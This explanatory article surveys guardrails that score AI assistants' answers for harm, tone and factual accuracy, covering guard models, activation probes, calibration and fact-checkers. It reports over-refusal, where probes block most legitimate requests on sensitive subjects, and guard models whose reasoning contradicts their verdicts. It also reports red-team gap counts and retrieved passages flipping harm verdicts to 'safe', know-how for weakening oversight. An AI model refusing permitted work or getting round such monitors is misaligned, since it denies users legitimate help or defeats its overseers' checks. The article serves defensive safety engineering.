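# Guardrails that score AI answers for tone, harm and factual confidence

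## How a guardrail checks an assistant's answer

A guardrail is software outside an AI assistant's answering model that checks the model's input or output and can change what the user receives. The answering model is usually a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to write replies. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls on AI systems, defines guardrails as controls that screen inputs and outputs "against content and safety policies". These policies vary by operator. Checks on answers commonly cover harm and false statements, and some also cover tone. The checks use scorers, which are models or rules that each give an answer a number on one criterion.

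### A question about warfarin

Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has sore knees and asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe. Harvard Health's *Arthritis pain relief while taking warfarin* answers nearly the same question from a reader. Ibuprofen can erode the stomach lining, and it hinders clotting by a different mechanism from warfarin's, so the two risks add up. Britain's NHS, in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, advises patients not to combine the drugs unless a doctor has agreed, and gives paracetamol as the safe everyday painkiller, at the lowest dose that works.

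The size of the danger is known fairly well. *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025) followed 51,794 Danish patients on anticoagulants, the class of drugs that includes warfarin. Bleeding that led to a hospital diagnosis was 1.79 times as frequent while patients were using ibuprofen. For ibuprofen and related drugs together, the rate rose from 3.5 to 6.3 episodes per 100 patient-years. At that rate, a few people who take the combination for a year will bleed badly, but most will not bleed.

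Suppose the assistant's draft tells a user who asks that ibuprofen is fine to take with warfarin, and wishes them a quick recovery. The tone is pleasant and none of the words are alarming, but the claim is false, and acting on it could cause bleeding.

Drafts like this are realistic. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians graded 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 patients' questions and rated between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Newer models do better on medical tests, but they still make errors for a guardrail to catch.

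### From request to delivery

Some guardrails check the request before it reaches the model. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) describes a pipeline that blocks unsafe requests and adds relevant passages from a database to safe ones before passing them to the model. The warfarin question would pass because asking it is harmless. The error appears only in the draft answer, which the scorers check before the user sees it.

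One way to get a number out of a scorer is to put a yes-or-no question to a second language model. Han and colleagues ask theirs whether the draft contains a hallucination (an inaccurate, invented or irrelevant statement). Such a model assigns a probability to every word with which it might begin its reply. The pipeline takes the ten likeliest first words, adds up the probabilities of those that amount to "yes" and those that amount to "no", and computes

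P(hallucination) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Han and colleagues treat any score of 0.5 or higher as a hallucination, so 0.5 is their threshold, the score at which the guardrail acts.

Other scorers check the same draft at the same time. IBM's guardrail, described in *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), runs separate detectors for things such as hateful language, self-harm, health advice and factual errors. They run in parallel, so the whole check takes only as long as the slowest detector. No detector receives the others' findings. The factual detector compares the draft with the most relevant passage from a trusted collection of texts, so its chance of catching the ibuprofen error depends heavily on whether that collection includes something like the NHS advice.

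A combination rule then turns the scores into one decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warfarin draft gets 0.03 for bad tone, 0.10 for harm and 0.75 for falsehood, and every threshold is 0.5. A rule that acts when any score crosses its threshold catches the draft. A rule that averages the three scores gets 0.29 and lets it through. OneShield leaves this step to a "policy manager", which waits for every detector to finish and can apply rules that combine their results. DeLuca and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows a person's name, and allows slightly edgy language, but blocks a sentence that contains both a name and any detected hate.

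Last, the guardrail either lets the answer through to the user or intervenes. It can block the answer, shorten it, rewrite it, add a caution, check it again or pass it to a person. OneShield usually passes, blocks or masks text. Han and colleagues send hallucinated answers to another model for repair. For the warfarin user, blocking the answer would avert the immediate danger but leave the question unanswered, whereas repairing it could supply the correct advice. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that a check on the output may stop a bad answer even when an attacker has already manipulated the model that wrote it.

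### What the model learned and what the guardrail adds

An assistant may also behave well because its developer trained it to. Developers can reward answers that human raters prefer, train a model to criticise and revise its own drafts against written principles, or teach it to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, stress that training gives statistical assurance. It makes some answers less likely without ruling them out. A guardrail acts on the model's inputs and outputs rather than on the model itself, so an operator can change a threshold or swap a scorer without retraining the model.

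Large developers use both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanied a family of models, describes models "trained to be safe", classifiers that monitor the two larger models' internal activity and can stop an answer partway, and scans of certain conversations that block unsafe output in real time. (The classifiers that read internal activity blur the boundary a little. They are still a separate component that can override the model, which is what counts for the definition.)

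OpenAI ran the main tests of harmful answers in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the surrounding safeguards switched off, to measure the model alone. Users of the finished product get the model and the guardrail together, so they may see fewer harmful answers than those tests suggest, and more blocked answers.

### Harm, truth and tone

A harm score is the estimated probability that an answer breaks a stated harm policy. Policies differ between operators, so an answer that breaks one operator's rules on medical advice may be acceptable under another's.

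A factual-confidence score is the estimated probability that an answer's claims are true. Many scorers measure only groundedness, which is whether a given source text supports a claim. A supported claim can still be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date.

A tone score is the estimated probability that an answer is rude, preachy or flattering, or sounds more certain than the evidence allows. A high score therefore indicates a problem for tone and harm, but not for factual confidence. OpenAI is interested in tone as well as harm, and reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats".

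An answer can fail one criterion without failing the others. A wrong date for a medieval battle is false but harmless, working instructions for a bomb are true but dangerous, and a correct answer can be unpleasant in tone. In the warfarin draft, however, the answer is dangerous because it is false, so changing the "yes" to "no, not unless your doctor agrees" would fix both problems. A harm scorer that responds only to alarming wording would miss the error. One that has learned about drug interactions might catch it, but on the same grounds as the factual scorer. OneShield's health-advice detector looks for explicit recommendations about what a person should do, so it could flag both the dangerous "yes" and the correct "no".

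Harm policies often leave out the overlap between harm and falsehood. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of harm classifiers, on 669,280 prompts asking for misinformation. The first two generations typically marked under 10% of the prompts unsafe, and the third marked 30–50% in most cases. Many of the prompts were plainly misleading but fit none of the classifiers' harm categories. The study tested requests rather than answers, but a false answer that fits no category poses the same problem.

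### Counting the errors

A guardrail can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an acceptable answer that it flags, and a miss is a faulty answer that it lets through. How many of each an operator should expect depends on the scorer and on the base rate, the share of answers in the traffic that really have the fault. Take 10,000 answers with a base rate of 1%, and a scorer that catches 90% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones:

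| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty answers | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the scorer's 585 flags are right, a share of about 15%, which is called its precision. The same scorer's flags would be right two times in three if the base rate were 10%, and less than 2% of the time if it were 0.1%. Raising the threshold usually removes false alarms but causes more misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

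OneShield shows the effect in practice. Its self-harm detector had a precision of 96% on a test set containing many self-harm texts. When DeLuca and colleagues ran it on passages that volunteers had submitted to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models, precision fell to 37.5%. The detector missed no self-harm passages there and wrongly flagged 0.24% of the acceptable ones, compared with 2% on the test set. Precision fell because genuine cases were very scarce. The figures imply between one and two per 1,000 passages.

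Harm is rare in ordinary chat too. OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, would break its harassment policy before any outside safeguard acts. For the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply, which leaves about 47 per 100,000. The company changed its method in between, so the difference is weak evidence of progress and a sign of how uncertain such small rates are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

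Major falsehoods are far more common than harassment. In OpenAI's chart for the first GPT-5 models, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8% of answers from the version that reasons before answering contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6% from the standard version. On a similar measure, which used a grading model that searches the web for errors, OpenAI found that the later GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well as its predecessors or slightly better. Even if the 4.8% rate has since fallen tenfold, major falsehoods would still be about fifty times as common as harassment. If two scorers are equally accurate, a flag for falsehood is therefore much more likely to be correct than a flag for harassment.

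These checks assume that somebody knows which answers are faulty, but experts can disagree. When OpenAI asked mental-health clinicians to judge whether answers in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

AUROC measures a scorer without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the scorer ranks a random faulty answer above a random acceptable one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a scorer with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms if faulty answers are rare. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a threshold of 0.5 would then catch almost nothing.

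Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a guardrail is well calibrated, about 30% of the answers it scores 0.3 have the fault. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of answers with similar scores, weighted by group size. If 600 answers score about 0.1 and 15% of them are faulty, while 400 score about 0.7 and 50% of them are faulty, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

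### Separate filters, then shared ones

Toxicity filters and hallucination checkers were developed separately. Tools such as Perspective API scored text for insults, threats and other abuse, and online platforms used them to moderate what people wrote. OpenAI's Moderation API (2022) and Llama Guard (2023) applied the same idea to conversations with language models. Meanwhile, people worried about invented facts built different tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, lists several that use a model's uncertainty about its own words as a sign of hallucination. It also lists LangKit, a toolkit that measures both sentiment and toxicity.

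Developers who wanted all these checks ran them side by side. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails (2023) offered content moderation, fact-checking and hallucination checks in one framework, and IBM has run OneShield internally since late 2023. Newer designs combine several checks in one model. *Persona Guardrail* uses a single language model to look for harmful answers, leaks of confidential information and claims to abilities the assistant does not have, and IBM's Granite Guardian covers both harm and groundedness.

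The scores are hard to act on together for four reasons, whether they come from three models or one. First, they mean different things. A 0.3 for bad tone is a chance of annoying someone, while a 0.3 for harm may be a chance of putting someone in hospital. Second, they can be on different scales, so a 0.6 may be routine from one scorer and a rare sign of trouble from another. Third, their errors are linked. A harm scorer and a factual scorer that learned the same mistake about ibuprofen will both pass the warfarin draft. Fourth, the faults need different fixes. Gentler wording can fix a rude answer, but it wouldn't fix the warfarin draft, which was already gentle.

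## Building the harm score

The developers of a harm scorer must first state the policy it will apply. They then collect examples of what the policy allows and forbids, train a model on them, and convert the model's output into a number.

### Writing the policy

Most harm scorers are guard models, language models trained to judge whether a text is harmful. Llama Guard set the usual pattern in 2023. It takes a list of forbidden categories and a text, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category the text falls under. ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Granite Guardian followed the same design in 2024, but *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that their category lists differ, which makes direct comparison harder.

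The lists of harm categories have grown. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) counts roughly 9 to 14 categories in earlier open guard models. The default policy in *SingGuard* (2026) has 27 categories and more than 80 finer types of risk, and HaloGuard's has 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories. Seventeen of HaloGuard's 46 parts describe harmless requests, because a policy has to state what it permits as well as what it forbids. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, the written rules for Claude models allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the chemical weapons treaty controls most strictly.

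The policy would have to forbid advice that could cause serious injury and permit accurate advice about the two drugs in the warfarin draft. A category headed "health advice" would cover both kinds of advice, so it would help little in scoring the draft.

### Collecting and labelling examples

Traditionally, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from those labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the safety policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what examples with the same label have in common, so if the labels are inconsistent, the rules it learns will be too.

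Labels near the policy line are often inconsistent. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, selected prompts from WildGuardMix, a common training set, that a group of classifiers had given a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Human annotators then relabelled 1,275 of these prompts, and the new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of them. Where several annotators judged the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both figures would have been higher for easier prompts, but prompts like these are the ones that score near a threshold.

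Answers have the same problem. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark labeled by a model, human annotators agreed with 81.6% of the labels overall but only 72.6% of those on answers designed to be borderline under the policy. Model annotators also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several on BeaverTails, another common training set, and found that any two gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples.

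All this limits what a benchmark score can mean. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable portion of its model's apparent false alarms were prompts that the benchmark had arguably mislabelled as safe. Developers have an obvious motive to blame the labels, but given how often annotators disagree, the criticism is probably at least partly right.

Developers can also generate examples from the written policy. For each harmful subcategory, HaloGuard's developers had a model write harmful requests, each with a harmless twin that keeps the subject and vocabulary but changes the purpose. The twin of a request for help forging a prescription might be a pharmacist's question about how to spot a forged one. A classifier that reacts only to the words "forged prescription" will get one of the two wrong, so training on both should make it less likely to rely on those words.

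HaloGuard, which so far checks only requests and not answers, was trained on about 1.26 million records. Across seven benchmarks, its smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests on average and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Synthetic prompts written by models are tidier and more uniform than those of real users. HaloGuard's developers tried to reduce this gap by imitating the style of real prompts.

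### From a verdict to a probability

The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on the labelled examples. Each example slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make the correct verdict more likely. Ferrao and colleagues trained one version to write only the verdict and another to state the user's purpose first, and the second was clearly more accurate. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained their model to write an explanation as well as a verdict. Because the verdict is much shorter than the explanation, they gave each of its words four times the weight so that the explanation wouldn't dominate the training.

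The verdict then becomes a number in the same way as the hallucination score in the warfarin example, with "unsafe" and "safe" in place of "yes" and "no". Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write the calculation in terms of logits, the raw values that a language model converts into word probabilities:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If "unsafe" has a logit of 1.0 and "safe" has 1.4, the score is 0.40. Wang and Li suggest thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for different operators, and only the 0.3 threshold would flag this answer.

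Qwen3Guard, a 2025 guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a third label for borderline cases, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in its strict mode and as safe in its loose mode. Wang and Li's comparison uses F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful texts that a scorer catches. On a set of prompts called Aegis, the mid-sized Qwen3Guard scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On another set, ToxicChat, it scored 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Neither mode suits both benchmarks, evidently because the people who labelled them had different standards for what counts as harmful.

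Wang and Li's further claim that Qwen3Guard's output, a short structured text, can't yield a usable probability seems too strong, because *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports confidence figures for the model. Qwen3Guard's confidence averaged around 80% on a set of harmless prompts that it had wrongly flagged. A guard model can therefore be confident and wrong, so its raw score needs a calibration check before anyone treats it as a probability.

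### Fixed categories, or a policy read at run time

A model trained on one list of categories can apply only that list, so if the policy changes, its developers usually have to relabel examples and retrain it. The alternative is to give the model the policy along with each text. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* come with default categories that an operator can narrow, extend or replace without retraining. Wang and Li imagine a bank that looks mainly for leaked data and fraudulent advice, and a creative-writing service that switches off the check for political content.

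The difference is large when the policy is unusual. Feng and colleagues ran several guard models on DynaBench, a benchmark of custom policies. Two sizes of Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, caught about 2% of the violations, while DynaGuard, which reads the policy it is given, caught 67–69%. Most of DynaBench's rules presumably fall outside Qwen3Guard's categories, so the result is weak evidence of how well it applies the categories it does have.

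Feng and colleagues trained a model to follow the policy it is given, using examples in which the recorded events stay the same and the rule changes. For instance, an AI system might send a document under one policy that permits it and another that forbids it. The 4-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict 89.3% of the time on their own test set. It scored 71.8% on DynaBench, below DynaGuard's 74–80%, so some of its skill seems to be specific to the kind of example it trained on.

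OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy as input and write out their reasoning about it before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that applied several policies at once and gave a model credit for a text only if it was right about every policy. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from. This is a harsh measure, since with ten policies, a model that judged each one correctly 93% of the time would get all ten right on only about 48% of texts if its errors were independent.

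OpenAI recommends such models when a policy changes often, when labelled examples are scarce, or when a clear explanation matters more than speed. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing, and the company uses small, fast classifiers to decide which texts need it.

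A guard model's written reasoning doesn't always match its verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that some models recognised a harm in their reasoning but then wrote "safe", while others reasoned towards "safe" but wrote "unsafe". They trained a new model on examples filtered for agreement between policy, reasoning and verdict, and adjusted its internal workings to keep reasoning and verdict linked, which made both kinds of contradiction less common. Accuracy hardly changed, with an average F1 of 81.6 on five sets of prompts, compared with 80.8 for the best earlier reasoning model.

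### Judging the answer with its question

"Yes, that's fine, just take it with food" is ordinary advice about ibuprofen. It becomes dangerous if the user has just mentioned taking warfarin, and a scorer that receives only the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to judge an answer together with the request. Anthropic's earlier safeguard used one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. The researchers replaced both with a single classifier that judges the answer in the context of the request. Testers then tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction. They found 13 serious gaps in the old system in about 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the new one in about 226,000. The new rate is roughly half the old one, but it is based on only 2 gaps. The single classifier cost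 about 50% more to run.

A harmful request doesn't make the answer harmful, since the answer might be a polite refusal or a crisis line number. Feng and colleagues therefore have their model judge the AI system's actions, and treat the user's request as evidence of what the system did rather than as a violation in itself.

### Reading the answering model's activations

A separate guard model has to process the whole conversation again after the answering model has done so. Some newer scorers avoid this by using the answering model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest of these scorers, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic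 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, which combines activations from every layer. SIREN first averages each activation over all the tokens in a text. It then fits one probe per layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero, and keeps only the activations with the largest weights. Layers whose probes did well on held-out examples count for more. Finally, a small neural network classifies the text using the chosen activations from all the layers. In one small model, using only 571 of 32,706 activations gave an average F1 of 84.0, compared with 85.8 for the best setting.

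On seven benchmarks, SIREN averaged an F1 of 86.7 using activations from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Qwen3Guard, a fine-tuned version of the same model, averaged 83.4. SIREN has only 14 million trainable parameters, and Jiao and colleagues estimate that a guard model needs about four times as much computation to run as SIREN does.

The comparison is somewhat tilted in SIREN's favor because Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, so it could learn what each one counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard still did better on two of them. A fairer test used a benchmark of models' written reasoning that SIREN hadn't trained on. The 8-billion-parameter version of SIREN beat its guard-model counterpart on that benchmark by 11.2 points on average, but the counterpart was Llama Guard 3, from 2024.

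### Dangerous subjects and dangerous requests

Harmful and harmless texts often use the same words, so scorers of every kind can wrongly flag a harmless text because of its subject. *GLiGuard* flagged harmless prompts that used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guard models on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attempts to manipulate a model. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%, and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.65%. The study's own model flagged none, but the test contained only harmless prompts, so a scorer that never flagged anything would do equally well.

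Probes could in principle avoid this mistake, because activations carry information about meaning as well as wording. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether they do. Schwarz built a probe for each of five open models from 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The probes then scored 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same subject, such as spreading malicious software and analysing it in an authorised investigation.

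The probes were almost perfect on the original kind of request, with an AUROC of 0.996–0.999, but their AUROC fell to 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At the thresholds already set, they caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones. The probe for one Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a popular test of over-refusal, so a good XSTest result does not guarantee that a probe will allow legitimate requests in sensitive fields.

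The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83–93% of pairs, but the same threshold has to work for every subject. Suppose the harmful request scores 0.9 and the harmless one 0.8 in a pair about malware, and 0.7 and 0.6 in a pair about fraud. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request will also block the harmless malware request. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on the remaining pairs was still 23–33%. More complex classifiers trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

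The training examples seem to cause much of the problem. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs instead, AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995 for the three models tested, so the activations did contain the distinction. Two other classifiers, which used only words or sequences of letters, scored at least 0.976 on the broad task but only 0.535–0.567 on the pairs, which is close to guessing. A scorer can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark by recognising vocabulary. This is a good reason to train on harmless twins, as HaloGuard's developers did.

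Schwarz's pairs are synthetic requests in English, not answers. No second person checked the labels, though an automated judge agreed with 94% of them. Schwarz didn't test SIREN, which was trained on much larger and more varied data. Some context is also missing from the text. If a user claims to be authorised to analyse malware, no scorer can confirm this from the words or the activations.

### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

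A probe that reacts to dangerous subjects can still be useful if its flags lead to a closer look instead of a refusal. Anthropic's system of January 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, works this way. A linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It averages its score over recent tokens, so that a single alarming word is less likely to trigger it. When the score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier, fine-tuned from the Claude Haiku 4.5 model, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two:

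z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Both scores are on a logit scale, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and positive numbers mean that harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −1.0, the combined score is 0.65, a probability of about 0.66. The classifier's score would have to be below about −2.4 to make the combined score negative, so the classifier can override the probe only with a fairly confident score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked well.

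The researchers tested the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring traffic without affecting what users receive. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the second check, and the full system marked about 5 (0.05%) for refusal. Anthropic compares this rate with 0.38% for the original system in 2025. A scorer that wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable answers, like the one in the earlier worked example, would refuse about 100 times as many.

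The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the new design look better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design, and it refused only 0.073%:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older design: separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
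| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it. Its main advantages are that it takes very little compute to run and that testers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all refusals. False alarms therefore make up at most 0.05% of traffic, and they probably account for most of the refusals, since requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably very rare. The policy also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The figure is a useful target, but an operator with dozens of categories, some as vague as harassment or health advice, probably can't expect to reach it.

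### When retrieved documents change the verdict

Many assistants, like the pipeline Han and colleagues describe, add retrieved documents to the user's request. If the guardrail receives the expanded request, the guard model reads the documents too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change the model's verdict.

She et al. took 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and added the five most relevant English Wikipedia passages to each. Eight language models then wrote about 54,000 answers. Five guard models judged every request and every answer, both with and without the passages. The answers stayed the same, so any change in the verdict came from the added text. The researchers call the share of changed verdicts the flip rate.

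The flip rate averaged 10.9% for requests, with individual guard models ranging from about 3% to 24%. For answers it averaged 8.4%, with a range of 5% to 15%. Among the flips on requests, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. She and colleagues checked 150 flips on answers by hand and found that 64% did the same. A model's stability on one task was a poor predictor of its stability on the other. For example, Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five models on requests but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers.

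The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because they look suspicious, about 14% of the verdicts on requests flipped, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. Perhaps guard models associate encyclopaedic prose with harmless content. A single passage caused most of the effect. Since the test requests were either harmful or deliberately tricky, the flip rate in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

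Two remedies helped only a little. Asking the larger of the two OpenAI models tested to reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Telling the five guard models to ignore the documents reduced flips on answers for all of them. On requests, it reduced flips for only three, and for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

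A simpler precaution is to give the harm scorer the user's original question and the answer, without the retrieved passages. A groundedness scorer needs those passages, so the two scorers would receive different inputs for the same draft.

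## Building the factual-confidence score

Most scorers measure either how well a given source supports an answer's claims or how certain the answering model is, meaning how strongly its probabilities favour one answer over the alternatives. Few directly measure whether the claims are true. Developers use words like "factuality" and "hallucination" for all three, so two scores with the same name may measure different things.

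### Support, truth and certainty

In the warfarin example, the draft's correctness, support and certainty could differ. If the assistant had retrieved a web page that wrongly recommends ibuprofen to people on warfarin, the false draft would be well supported. Correct advice to avoid ibuprofen would be unsupported if the assistant had retrieved only a leaflet on knee exercises. A model that learned the mistake in training might give the same wrong answer every time, with high certainty.

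*Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports with citations, divides research on factuality in a similar way. Some researchers check whether the cited sources imply a claim, and others compare the claim with known correct answers.

Labels can also blur the difference between a contradicted claim and an unverified one. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), the checker's instructions count a claim as unsupported if Wikipedia contradicts it or if the checker finds no evidence for it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four labels instead: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. The finer labels are more useful to a guardrail, because a contradicted claim about warfarin needs correcting, while an unverified one may only need a better search.

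### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a sentence in the draft says that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug, is available without a prescription, and is safe to take with warfarin. The first two claims are true and the third is false and dangerous, so no single verdict fits the whole sentence. The 2023 method FActSCORE splits sentences into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. Many later checkers do something similar.

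The splitting can itself cause errors. A checker can't verify "It is fine to take with warfarin" until "it" is replaced with "ibuprofen", and a wish for a quick recovery contains nothing to check. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several checkers that deal with such problems. For example, VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and DnDScore both splits the text and restores missing context.

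### Comparing claims with a source

A groundedness scorer compares each claim with a source text. It needs a source that covers the question, and it can't catch an error that also appears in the source. MiniCheck, from 2024, showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at this task.

The main public benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 human-labelled test claims from 11 datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best systems scored about 79% in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's own checker scored 79.5%, level with the best published system. They founded the company that sells the checker, but they froze the checker before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

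GauntletScore asks two fast commercial models a closed question about each part of a claim. It also queries a slower general-purpose model unless both fast models find the claim supported with high confidence. The checker starts from even odds, adjusts them by a limited amount after each reply, and accepts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. The fast models settled 20% of the claims without the slower one, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct.

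Two checkers with similar balanced accuracy can make very different errors. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, while one of its fast models, used alone, accepted 89.1% and caught 66.6%. The better choice depends partly on how common unsupported claims are. In the largest dataset, RAGTruth, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. Calculated from its rates on that dataset, GauntletScore caught about 1,150 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 2,280 supported ones, so about a third of its flags were right. The fast model caught about 1,000 and wrongly flagged about 1,100, so nearly half of its flags were right. An operator who blocks flagged answers might well prefer the fast model, despite its lower benchmark score.

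Checkers also often miss a single wrong detail in a long text that is otherwise right. One of the datasets pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. GauntletScore topped the leaderboard for this dataset but caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, while the fast model caught 21. GauntletScore was right on 15 claims that the fast model got wrong, and eight of these depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time, which is some evidence for splitting an answer before checking it. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, all the leading systems scored about 60%, not far above guessing.

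These checks are still necessary with newer answering models. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so 6.5% to 19.2% of the time.

### Searching for evidence

If no one supplies a source, the checker can look for one. SAFE, from 2024, uses a language model to split an answer into claims, run web searches for each claim, and judge whether the results support it. This takes time and money, since a long answer may contain a dozen or more claims.

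*EAVer* (2026) cuts the number of searches. Its model splits the answer into claims, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same person or thing. It searches only if a group contains a claim with medium or low confidence. The weakness is that a mistake rated high-confidence never triggers a search. If the checking model had also wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, it could pass the draft without looking anything up.

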